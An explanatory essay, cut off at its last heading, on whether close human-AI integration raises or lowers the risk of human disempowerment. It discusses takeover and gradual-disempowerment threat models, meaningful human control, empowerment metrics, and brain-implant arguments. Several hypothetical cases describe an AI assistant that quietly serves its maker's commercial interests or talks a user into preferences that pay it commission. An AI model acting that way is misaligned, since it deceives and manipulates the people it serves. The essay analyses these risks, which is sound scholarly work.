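# Whether human-AI symbiosis reduces or increases the risk of human disempowerment

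## What human-AI symbiosis and human disempowerment mean

Human-AI symbiosis is a lasting, close working relationship in which a person and an AI system each contribute to thinking or deciding. Human disempowerment is humanity's loss of the ability to command resources or influence important outcomes. Some people think that joining humans closely to AI systems, through shared work, personal AI agents or brain implants, is the best way for humans to stay in control. Others expect that same closeness to make humans lose control. They disagree partly about future facts that nobody knows yet. Much of the disagreement, though, arises because both terms have several meanings and because people claim "more" or "less" risk without saying what they are comparing it with.

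### Licklider's partnership

The idea of symbiosis with computers goes back to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, written when getting results from a computer took more than a week. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, whose larva feeds in the tree's ovary. He quoted a dictionary definition of symbiosis, "living together in intimate association, or even close union, of two dissimilar organisms", and proposed that people and computers could form such a pair, each doing easily what the other does badly.

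His evidence that people needed this was a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tracked what he did during the hours he considered work. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements to a common scale. On one occasion, a judgement that took a few seconds required several hours of calculation first. He admitted that the sample was inadequate. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that his choice of problems had depended more on whether the clerical work was feasible than on his intellectual ability.

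So in his division of labour, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations for which the computer had no routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into testable models, run simulations, look things up, plot, calculate, and make elementary evaluations of suggested courses of action. Licklider gave it "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern recognition, and kept for people every role that controlled the direction of the work. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of frameworks for human-AI collaboration, is therefore generous in classing his machine as a "co-equal partner", in contrast to the mere tool that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman recommends. Licklider's computer differs from a tool mainly in that it helps people while they are still formulating the problem, by exposing flaws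 in their reasoning, whereas an ordinary program of 1960 needed a fully formulated problem to start from.

He also named two arrangements that he did not count as symbiosis. In the first, which he called the "mechanically extended man", using J. D. North's phrase, the operator supplies all the initiative and the machine only extends the operator's arm or eye. In the second, engineers meant to automate a system fully but could not, so people remain to fill the gaps, "more to help than to be helped". Later writers would call the second a form of displacement, the use of AI that removes a person's contribution or influence, as opposed to augmentation, which extends what a person can do while the person still decides. The two can look alike from the outside, because a person filling gaps may be as busy as Licklider's scientist.

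Licklider allowed that the partnership might not last. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he thought it sensible to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative in human history, but he did not discuss who would hold power afterward.

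### Five forms of integration

Integration means how closely the human and AI parts connect. Licklider's "very close coupling" covers only part of the range. At the loose end, the AI gives advice and the person acts. SAGE, the computerised air-defence system that the United States built in the 1950s, worked this way when it suggested courses of action to its operators.

In a shared workflow, a human and an AI work on the same object. Licklider described an engineer and a computer writing on one display surface. The engineer sketches a rough table, the computer redraws it precisely, and the engineer corrects the computer's data. A programmer and a coding assistant now work in much the same way when they edit the same file.

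In delegation under supervision, the AI does a whole task and a person approves the result. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design blueprint for AI support in virtual and augmented reality, describes a hypothetical air traffic control room. An AI drafts the routing queue, people handle conflicts manually, and the shift manager can reverse any clearance before it goes out.

A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. In early 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received an implant from the company Neuralink. Some weeks later he played online chess by intending to move the cursor.

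Full merger, or uploading, would run a person's mind as software. Nobody has done this, so the example here is a thought experiment, which the economist Robin Hanson developed in a 2016 book. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises his scenario, in which uploaded humans would form an economy too fast for anyone else to compete in, and competition would fill it mostly with short-lived copies of a few ultra-productive individuals. Nearly everyone now alive would have no part in that world, even though human minds would run it.

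Ranking these cases by how much the AI decides would give a different order from ranking them by closeness. Arbaugh's implant is in his brain, but it only translates his intended movements, and he picks the chess moves. The air traffic manager has no physical link to the AI, yet the AI has written nearly everything the manager approves. Anyone arguing about "closer integration" therefore has to say whether they mean a tighter connection or a larger share of the decisions for the AI.

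### Who benefits from a symbiosis

Licklider's fig tree and insect both benefit from their symbiosis, but the word's usual meaning in biology doesn't require mutual benefit. Albert Bernhard Frank coined "symbiotismus" in 1877 for the partnership in lichens, and soon afterwards Anton de Bary defined symbiosis as the living together of unlike organisms, whatever the effect on them. Some biologists long wanted to limit the word to relationships that benefit both organisms. According to *Structural plasticity in root-fungal symbioses*, that debate is over, and current textbooks apply the word to any close, long-term relationship between organisms of different species.

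*A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* describes the usual way of dividing symbiosis, by its effect on each partner's genetic fitness. In mutualism both partners gain, in commensalism one gains and the other is unaffected, and in parasitism one gains and the other loses. In *Common themes in nutrient acquisition by plant symbiotic microbes*, the PAMGO Consortium, which standardises terms for the genes of plant-associated microbes, treats the three as a continuum and strongly discourages using "symbiosis" as a synonym for mutualism. A relationship can also change from one category to another. *A realism-based approach to an ontological representation of symbiotic interactions* gives the example of a colony of *Staphylococcus aureus*, which can live on a person without doing harm and later turn into an infection.

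*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) describes the same drift in a hypothetical chatbot user, who can either investigate the surrounding world, which takes effort, or ask the machine, which is easier but less reliable. The user asks, and the machine learns about the user and fits its answers to the user's views. Meanwhile the user gets worse at investigating, so investigating takes more effort and the user keeps returning to the machine. By the end, the machine gains information and the user has lost the ability to work with the environment, a pattern the paper calls characteristic of parasitism. Its simulation, which gives user, machine and environment just two states each, shows that user and machine can become coupled enough to count as a single individual on an information-theoretic measure. The paper is not evidence that real users decline, because Hu-Bolz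 and Stovold wrote the decline into the scenario. It does illustrate the point about vocabulary, since the relation is no less close at the parasitic stage than before.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes the term "conditional mutualism" because a relationship that strengthens both parties can become exploitative if one shifts burdens onto the other or takes a disproportionate share of the benefits. Calling a human-AI relationship symbiotic therefore describes how close it is and how long it lasts, but separate evidence is needed to show whether the person benefits overall.

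### What people lose when they lose power

Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowered humans as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This condition is the last step in their argument about economies, cultures and states that stop depending on people. They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment.

Under relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may grow richer from assets or state payments, but their share of influence shrinks. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Under absolute disempowerment, which is harsher, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become hard to afford, or people live under rules they cannot understand without AI.

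Relative disempowerment can be hard to notice when people live as well as before. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a model in which humans hold a share $x$ of all resources and get a payoff of $1 - e^{-sx}$ from it, where $s$ is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans hold everything and $s$ is 1, so the payoff is about 0.63. If AI triples the productivity of whatever humans hold, they can get the same payoff with one third of the resources while AI controls the other two thirds.

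Kulveit and colleagues think something has gone wrong in that world. Even if the quality of life never fell below today's level, they would count it an enormous loss that humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards ends of its own choosing. A reader who cares only about how well people live would not object. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, faces the same difficulty in a larger case, where humans keep a flourishing Earth and AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He leaves somewhat open whether this is disempowerment, because he finds it hard to separate that question from whether it is bad.

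Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, also separates what happens to individuals from what happens to humanity. Individuals suffer domination when someone holds illegitimate power over them, and incapacitation when they lose the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful projects. Humanity suffers disenfranchisement when humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. A woman with a superb AI assistant might run her own affairs better than anyone could in 2020, even though nobody's vote has any effect on where society goes. A dictator with an AI-run police force might dominate everyone else without disenfranchising humanity, because on Bales's definition one man's whims count as human influence. This matters for symbiosis because a merger that left a handful of augmented people in charge would keep "humans" in control without helping anyone else.

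Humans can also lose power quickly or slowly. In a takeover, AI systems seize power against human wishes. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose power through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, with no coordinated seizure, and each transfer may be voluntary and even sensible. A person who takes part in an AI system's decisions might notice a sudden seizure and interrupt it, but in the gradual case, working with AI like this is one of the ways the transfers happen.

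On some accounts, people can hand over decisions without being disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They speak of permanent human disempowerment only when people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's course for good and have no realistic way to restore it. This condition is stricter than the definition in Kulveit and colleagues, and one can apply it to any human-AI partnership by asking whether the people in it could still undo it.

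### Why AI can gain power without people losing it

Many warnings about AI rest on the inference that if AI systems acquire power, humans will lose it. Bales shows that this inference is invalid as it stands, because "power" means different things in the two claims. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. A researcher who cures cancer gains money and options, and other people gain health, so one party's power-to can grow along with everyone else's. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, and when it is illegitimate it always subordinates someone. The standard reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. This is a reason to expect them to seek power-to, and it implies nothing about humans without a further premise.

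Bales considers two ways to supply the missing premise. The first is that AI systems might use their abilities to control people, either to exploit human labour or to prevent interference. They would have to fall in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to overpower humans but not so strong that human work and resistance no longer matter to them. The argument is also most straightforward if force serves the AI better than trade, but among human nations trade is often the better option. The second is that AI systems might take resources that people need, without any interest in controlling anyone. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, but the damage becomes radical only if some systems have goals so broad that they absorb resources without limit. Bales considers the existing arguments for these strong premises speculative and the matter unsettled.

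Humans can also lose power even if no AI system seeks it. A small group could use AI to disempower everyone else, or widespread deployment of AI could make the world too complex for people to understand and shape.

For a human-AI partnership, this means tracking power-to and power-over separately. For example, a stock trader might double her returns by working with an AI. Both she and the AI have become more capable, and so far nobody has lost anything. But if she can no longer trade without the AI, and the firm that supplies it can change its advice at will, the firm has gained power over her even though her power-to has grown. Measuring only her returns would not reveal this dependence.

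### Risk compared with what

Whether symbiosis raises or lowers the risk of disempowerment depends on the baseline it is compared with. People in this dispute mostly compare it with either equally capable AI acting without people or a world that relies on AI much less, usually without stating which.

On a regional electricity grid, an AI could draft the schedule for which power stations run and when, and engineers in the control room could check, amend and approve it. Whether this partnership lowers or raises the risk of disempowerment depends on the alternative. It lowers the risk compared with letting the AI schedule the grid alone, because the engineers catch some errors, still know how the grid works, and can refuse a draft. It raises the risk compared with having engineers write the schedule themselves using conventional software, because they now practise reviewing rather than scheduling,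 and the operator would find the AI harder to remove each year.

Suppose, for illustration, that the operator's chance of permanently losing control of the grid is 40 per cent if the AI runs it alone, 10 per cent under the partnership and 1 per cent with little AI. The partnership lowers the risk by 30 percentage points compared with the AI alone but raises it by 9 compared with little AI. An advocate and a critic could accept all three figures and still disagree about adopting the partnership because they expect different outcomes without it. If $q$ is the probability that turning down the partnership leads to the AI running the grid alone, and the only other outcome is little AI, the risk of turning it down is $1 + 39q$ per cent. This exceeds the partnership's 10 per cent when $q$ is above about 0.23, so the partnership can be the safer choice even if the chance of full automation is well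 below half.

A separate question is therefore how realistic the low-reliance world is. Kulveit and colleagues give reason to doubt it, arguing that companies that insist on strict human oversight may lose out to those that cede control, and that countries that forgo AI's economic benefits may end up weaker than those that don't. The same competition could also undermine the partnership. If a control room with little AI is too slow and expensive to compete, engineers who take an hour to check a schedule may later be too slow and expensive as well. The partnership would then have been a stage on the way to AI working alone, like Licklider's "interim".

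Leaving a partnership also does not put the parties where they would have been had they never entered it. Mohseni distinguishes what each party would have had without the other from what each would get if cooperation now broke down, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. Suppose that a breakdown would leave humans with 60 per cent of what they had before AI. A deal that gives them 80 per cent is then better than walking away, and they may accept it peacefully, even though they would have done better if the two parties had never met. On a smaller scale, engineers who switch off the scheduling AI after ten years are left with a control room staffed by people who have not written a schedule in a decade.

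## When a person controls a joint human-AI system

An engineer who approves an AI's draft schedule for the electricity grid may say that she controls the grid. People who agree with her may mean that she is present when the schedule goes out, that she can veto it, that she steers it (had she wanted a different schedule, a different one would have gone out), or that she is accountable if the power fails. Showing that she has control in one of these senses doesn't show that she has it in the others.

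Presence is the weakest of the four. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, mention a person whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on. The process needs that person, but they lack the information and the options to influence it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* also points out that involving a person guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

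### Veto and blame at Three Mile Island

A veto gives a person more control, provided she can tell when to use it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where the operators overruled the automatic safety system. Maintenance workers had accidentally cut off part of the water supply. The reactor shut itself down as designed and backup pumps started, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they decided there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

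A front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error, and a presidential commission wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But the designers had left out the gauge, and managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began. She calls people in the operators' position a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish sees the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people.

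The operators at Three Mile Island were present, had a veto and were held responsible for the result, yet the outcome was the opposite of what they intended. An organisation that puts a person beside an AI may get someone to blame without getting anyone who controls the system. Elish notes that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to say what would make human control "meaningful", a word that entered the debate through campaigns about autonomous weapons. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is morally responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside, so a reason they recognise has no effect on what they do. Someone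 who has been brainwashed does respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the two requirements to people and machines acting together.

Their tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A good record does not show that a system meets this condition, which also covers how the system would respond in other circumstances. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but researchers then found that it was relying on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. In the grid control room, the engineer and the AI may have agreed about every schedule for a year. But the AI tracks her reasons only if its schedule would change if, say, a hospital's backup generator broke and she had a new reason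 to protect that district.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be both able to understand what it can do and aware that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone means well and the necessary knowledge exists, but nobody is in a position to prevent an accident.

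Neither condition for meaningful control requires anyone to intervene at the moment of action. An airline pilot with a split second to avoid a collision normally defers to the automatic avoidance system, but can still be responsible because of the checks that were or were not part of the preparation for the flight. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, were operating the switches themselves but lacked meaningful control.

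The account leaves a large, openly acknowledged gap on the question of disempowerment. The system must track human reasons, but they need not be the user's. They may belong to a designer, a company or a legislator, and they may be bad reasons. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. Likewise, a personal AI assistant that reliably served its maker's commercial interests could be under meaningful human control while its user controlled very little.

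### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education, policing and the courts. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

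The abilities listed in Article 14 of the EU AI Act amount to a veto and the understanding needed to use it. The operators at Three Mile Island had only the veto. Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it does not require the overseer to set the system's aims. A control room could therefore comply even if the engineer had no say in what the AI's schedules were meant to achieve.

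The obligation does not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the high-risk rules were due to begin in August 2026, but technical standards and guidance were running late and the EU postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

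### "The only one steering"

*Cyborgism*, a 2023 proposal for using language models in AI safety research, sets a far stricter standard. OpenAI had recently published a plan to hand much of this research to automated assistants, with people mostly supervising. *Cyborgism* recommends training "cyborgs" instead, people who work a language model through specialised tools and know its behaviour so well that it becomes almost part of their own thinking. The proposal holds that the human in such a system is in control "because the human is the only one steering", which requires more than being the most powerful party.

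The proposal describes thinking as many small moves. An agent steers its thinking when its preferences nudge some of those moves in the same direction, and the nudges add up until the thinking ends where the preferences point. The proposal relies on base models, which have learned only to predict how a text continues. According to the proposal, these models have no preferences about where a text should go, so the human can supply all of them. Its main example of a suitable tool is Loom, an interface that shows a model's possible continuations as branches of a tree. The person cuts off the branches that wander and continues from the ones that look promising.

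Suppose, though, that Loom offers a researcher four continuations of her plan, and all four assume she needs more data. Whichever she picks, the plan will keep that assumption. She could type a different continuation herself, if she thought of one. An otherwise enthusiastic commenter on the post objected along these lines, saying that steering also happens within the model's contributions and that the claim is false if stated without conditions. The commenter called the idea that the human stays in charge a hunch that people needed to probe, and no one had said how to tell whether it was true in a given case.

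The paper had already acknowledged much of this. It described a significant risk of building systems with a human in the loop where "the human is not the source of agency", and linked this risk to the lack of formal statements of many intuitions about agency. Until someone provided them, the work would have to rely on the good judgement of the researchers involved. This is a problem because a researcher whose thinking the model had quietly steered would be badly placed to notice.

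Even if the standard can be met with base models, it excludes most AI products. *Cyborgism* warns that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape the model, gradually make a model more goal-directed. Companies train nearly all the assistants they sell with such methods. *Cyborgism* also predicts a constant temptation to make useful tools more like agents. It says autonomous agents will disempower humanity by default unless people manage to coordinate, and it presents cyborgs as a way to get as much useful research as possible out of AI before that happens, rather than as a permanent defence.

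### When the AI is part of the person

If an AI became part of someone's mind, it might seem pointless to ask whether the person or the AI is in control. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that objects outside the head can become parts of a mind. Piumsomboon summarises this "extended mind" thesis as the view that thinking can span the brain, the body, artefacts and social structures. The best-known example is Otto, a man with memory loss who uses a notebook to look up things other people would remember. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his mind because it does for him what memory does for others.

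This suggests a quick argument that close integration is safe:

1. An AI that a person relies on as Otto relies on his notebook is part of that person.
2. A part of a person cannot disempower that person.
3. So an AI of this kind cannot disempower the person who relies on it.

Some would reject the first premise and say that Otto merely uses his notebook. But the second premise is false even if the first is true. The agoraphobic's fear is part of their mind, yet it keeps them from doing what they have decided is right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the extended mind as a reason for applying the conditions of control to machines as well as brains. A mechanism that belongs to the extended person still has to respond to that person's own reasons.

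Suppose that Otto's notebook rewrites its own entries at night. On Thursday he writes that he has promised to visit his sister on Sunday. By Friday morning the entry has changed to a promise to attend a sale at a furniture shop. He trusts the notebook as much as ever, so he goes to the sale. He is as closely integrated with the notebook as before, but he no longer controls how he spends his Sunday. He has lost control because the changes are not guided by anything he cares about and he has no way to find out about them. The mere fact that the notebook changes would not be enough, since ordinary memories change too and no one concludes that people's own brains disempower them.

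A commercial assistant can respond to its maker's reasons as well as its user's. Suppose a woman has relied for years on an assistant to decide which of her messages she needs to see. One night its maker updates it to put messages from firms that pay the maker first. The assistant now tracks the maker's reasons, and people at the company understand the change and know they are responsible for it. The system therefore passes both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tests if the maker's reasons count as the relevant ones. But the woman has less control than she had the day before over what she reads and, indirectly, over what she thinks about. If the extended mind thesis is true and the assistant is part of her mind, the company has altered her mind while she slept, which is more serious than changing a tool she uses.

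Piumsomboon accepts that technology can extend the self, and so wants users to be able to see how a system influences them, refuse or override what it does, and withdraw consent. If the woman had received clear notice of the update and been able to refuse it, her position would have been much closer to that of a person who decides to change her own habits.

### Putting a number on influence

*Cyborgism* lacked a way to tell who is steering, and information theory supplies a partial one. Suppose that the same woman takes a holiday every month and wants to spend it either by the sea or in the mountains. Beforehand the two are equally likely. Let $X$ be what she wants and $Y$ what her assistant books. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. If the booking matches her wish with probability $p$, whichever wish it is, then

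$$I(X;Y) = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

When the booking always matches, $H(1)$ is 0 and her preference carries 1 bit of information about the outcome. When it matches 90 per cent of the time, $H(0.9)$ is about 0.47, which leaves 0.53 bits. When it matches half the time, her preference carries 0 bits. She still gets the holiday she wants in about half the months, but only by luck. Her success rate alone doesn't show that the result would have been the same if nobody had asked her.

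By the same arithmetic, an engineer who is free to choose among eight equally likely schedules contributes 3 bits, while one who can only accept or reject a draft contributes at most 1 bit. If she accepts 99 per cent of drafts, each decision contributes about 0.08 bits on average. The schedules may still reflect what she wants, because the AI may have learned to draft what she would accept. In that case her influence comes almost entirely through the AI's training, and whoever controls the training can take that influence away.

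The measure misses two kinds of failure. First, it measures whether outcomes depend on her preference, not whether they satisfy it, so an assistant that always booked the opposite of what she wanted would also score 1 bit. This failure is easy to catch by looking at the bookings. The second, more serious failure is an assistant that changes her preference before booking. Suppose seaside hotels pay the higher commission in half the months and mountain hotels in the other half, regardless of what she originally wanted. Each month the assistant talks her into whichever pays more and then books it. Her preference at the time of booking always matches the outcome, so the assistant scores 1 bit, the same as a perfectly obedient one, even though the score between her original preference and the booking is 0 bits.

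Measuring from her original wish would expose this assistant, but it would also penalise one that gave her a good reason to change her mind by warning her about avalanches. Telling the two apart requires deciding which changes in her preferences are her own, as in the case of Otto's notebook, and the formula provides no way to do that. How much AI systems change what people want is an empirical question, but a high score on this measure would not be evidence that they leave people's preferences unchanged.

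### Counting what a person could do

Some researchers measure what a person can bring about, rather than what the person prefers. *AvE* (2020), by Yuqing Du and colleagues, proposes that an AI can assist people without guessing their goals if it increases their "empowerment", roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states they can reach. A person who can reach eight such states has 3 bits of empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), by Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, compares two people in locked rooms, one of whom has a key. The person with the key has more empowerment even if she never leaves, because she can reach more states.

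Empowerment in this basic form is generous to people who have switches that they don't understand. The operators at Three Mile Island could bring about very different futures by turning pumps on and off, and their trouble was that they couldn't tell which switch led to which future. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to deal with this. They count the goals that a person could reach given her information, her mental limits and the likely behaviour of others. If $V(g)$ is the probability that she reaches goal $g$ when she tries to, her power is

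$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V(g)^{\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is a number above 1 that penalises unreliable control. With $\zeta = 2$, a person who can choose between two certain results has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses has four results within reach, each with probability one half. The sum is $4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 1$, so she has 0 bits.

Their AI agent neither knows nor guesses what anyone wants, because they think that preferences change and that nobody can identify them reliably from behaviour. This has one advantage in the holiday example. An assistant rewarded for satisfying preferences can gain by making them easier to satisfy, whereas one rewarded for keeping many goals within reach gains nothing directly by changing which of those goals the person has. But if somebody else talked her out of wanting the mountain holiday, her score would stay the same,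 since both holidays would remain open to her. Measures of this kind therefore can't detect a change in what people want either.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

An AI that increases its user's empowerment may reduce someone else's. Yang and colleagues tested this in simulations on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked towards a goal that moved whenever they reached it, while an AI assistant moved the boxes. In some runs the assistant had learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and in others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions influenced the state of the grid three steps later, and compared this with the bystander's influence when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less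 influence than with the random assistant.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant had no reason to harm the bystander. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would never have helped the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as noise, while the other assistant's calculations already assumed random movement.

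These percentages measure how often bystanders lost influence, not how much, because the definition counts any decrease. The simulated people also followed fixed rules, whereas real colleagues would complain or find a workaround. The experiment does establish that the assistant's objective matters a good deal when the assistant is powerful. In the bottom row, the layouts and the assistant's abilities are the same, but the rate is 27 per cent under one objective and 96 per cent under the other.

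Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the others. The user reached significantly fewer goals with the new assistant.

A plain sum also doesn't depend on how power is distributed. Two people with 1 bit each have the same total as one person with 2 bits and another with none. In the simplest version of their objective, Heitzig and Potham therefore add up a penalty of $2^{-W}$ for each person. The equal pair has a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$ and the unequal pair $\tfrac{1}{4} + 1 = 1.25$, so an AI with this objective would favour equal distributions. It would also work hardest to protect anyone about to lose their last bit. *A Fair Objective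 for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds its objective in similar layers, from a person's ability to reach a single goal, to her power over all her possible goals, to the power of everyone now and in the long run. At each layer someone has to decide how much one goal, one person or one year counts against another. Yang and colleagues, who gave the user and the bystander equal weight, say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

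## The argument that merging with AI lets people keep up

Some people in the technology industry expect human control to fail once AI becomes capable enough, and they want to join people to AI before that happens. Elon Musk's Neuralink, which makes brain implants, is one attempt to do this. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes its vision as speeding up the exchange of information between people and machines to achieve symbiosis with AI. Musk predicted data rates "vastly exceeding the world record by orders of magnitude", according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Merge* (2017) that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario".

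Their case rests on four premises:

1. People will lose control because AI becomes far more capable than they are.
2. A closer link between people and AI narrows the gap in capability.
3. People keep control if the gap stays narrow.
4. The link can arrive before AI gets too far ahead.

Unlike Musk's version of the argument, which is mainly about speed, Altman's is mainly about conflict. He thinks two species that both want to be dominant will fight, because only one can be. His claim is one way to supply the premise that Bales found missing from arguments that people must lose power if AI gains it. Altman's remedy is "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". But whether an AI cares about the person it is connected to depends on how its makers trained it, however close the connection is.

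Altman's merge doesn't need an implant either. He counts becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as a form of it. In 2017 he thought the merge had already begun, because phones controlled what people did and social media feeds determined how they felt. He was becoming extremely addicted to the internet himself until he made a real effort to resist. By his account, then, he lost some control over himself in the first years of the merge.

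Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Humanity's Next Leap* argues more cautiously that augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up with what AI will unleash, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether any technology will let people keep pace. It predicts that headsets and earphones will matter more than surgery, and says that a better user interface might be enough.

### Ten bits a second

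The claim that a brain-computer link would narrow the gap with AI depends on what slows people down. Jiang criticises the view that the brain is a fast computer limited by slow output. On this view, thoughts form faster than people can type or speak them, so a device that read thoughts directly would remove the delay. In 2023, when Neuralink was seeking its first volunteer for an implant with 1,024 electrodes, Musk claimed that such devices would hugely increase data transfer into and out of human brains, as Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023) recounts.

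Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. They count only differences that change the outcome of a task. A fast typist who produces 10 characters a second conveys about 10 bits a second, because each character is easy to guess from the preceding letters and so carries only about 1 bit. Pressing a key harder adds nothing, because the text stays the same. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that the figure is an average across activities such as speaking, reading, memorising digits and solving Rubik's cubes. The senses take in information far faster. The six million light-sensitive cones in one eye each produce about 270 bits a second, or some 1.6 billion bits a second in total.

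If the limit of 10 bits per second lies in choosing what to do next, bypassing the fingers won't remove it. Meister told Scientific American that Musk could communicate with a computer no faster through a brain connection than by telephone. Sending more data into the brain probably wouldn't help either, because the eyes already deliver about a hundred million times more than a person acts on, and another input channel would compete for the same limited attention. In *As we may think and be*, Serruya (2015) likewise expected a direct interface to run into the brain's limits on attention and multitasking.

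The estimate is open to dispute. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes a rival implant, puts the ceiling at less than 50 bits a second. That is five times higher, but it is still a ceiling, and Angle's business would benefit if there were none. Paradromics claims in *Think Fast* that its device transfers over 200 bits a second, but that figure measures how much information the hardware can carry and doesn't show that anyone can make choices at that rate.

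Jiang points out that all the human measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out that people form plans faster than their bodies can express them. Jiang still expects diminishing returns from adding electrodes, and distinguishes the signals that electrodes record, the brain states that software can tell apart, and the information that a person can select, confirm and express. More electrodes record far more signals. They also make decoding more reliable, because even a simple choice can be hard to detect in noisy brain activity. But the person still has to form the next intention and recognise it as theirs.

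Uploading a skill would also be hard because a pattern copied from one pianist's brain would have to fit another person's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice without replacing it, and leaves open whether a device could write facts or concepts into the brain.

For a paralysed person who taps a screen with a mouth stick, an implant can close most of the gap in speed with other people. A healthy person can already produce about 10 bits a second with a keyboard. If the human limit is 50 bits a second, a perfect interface would make them at most five times faster.

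### How much an interface saves

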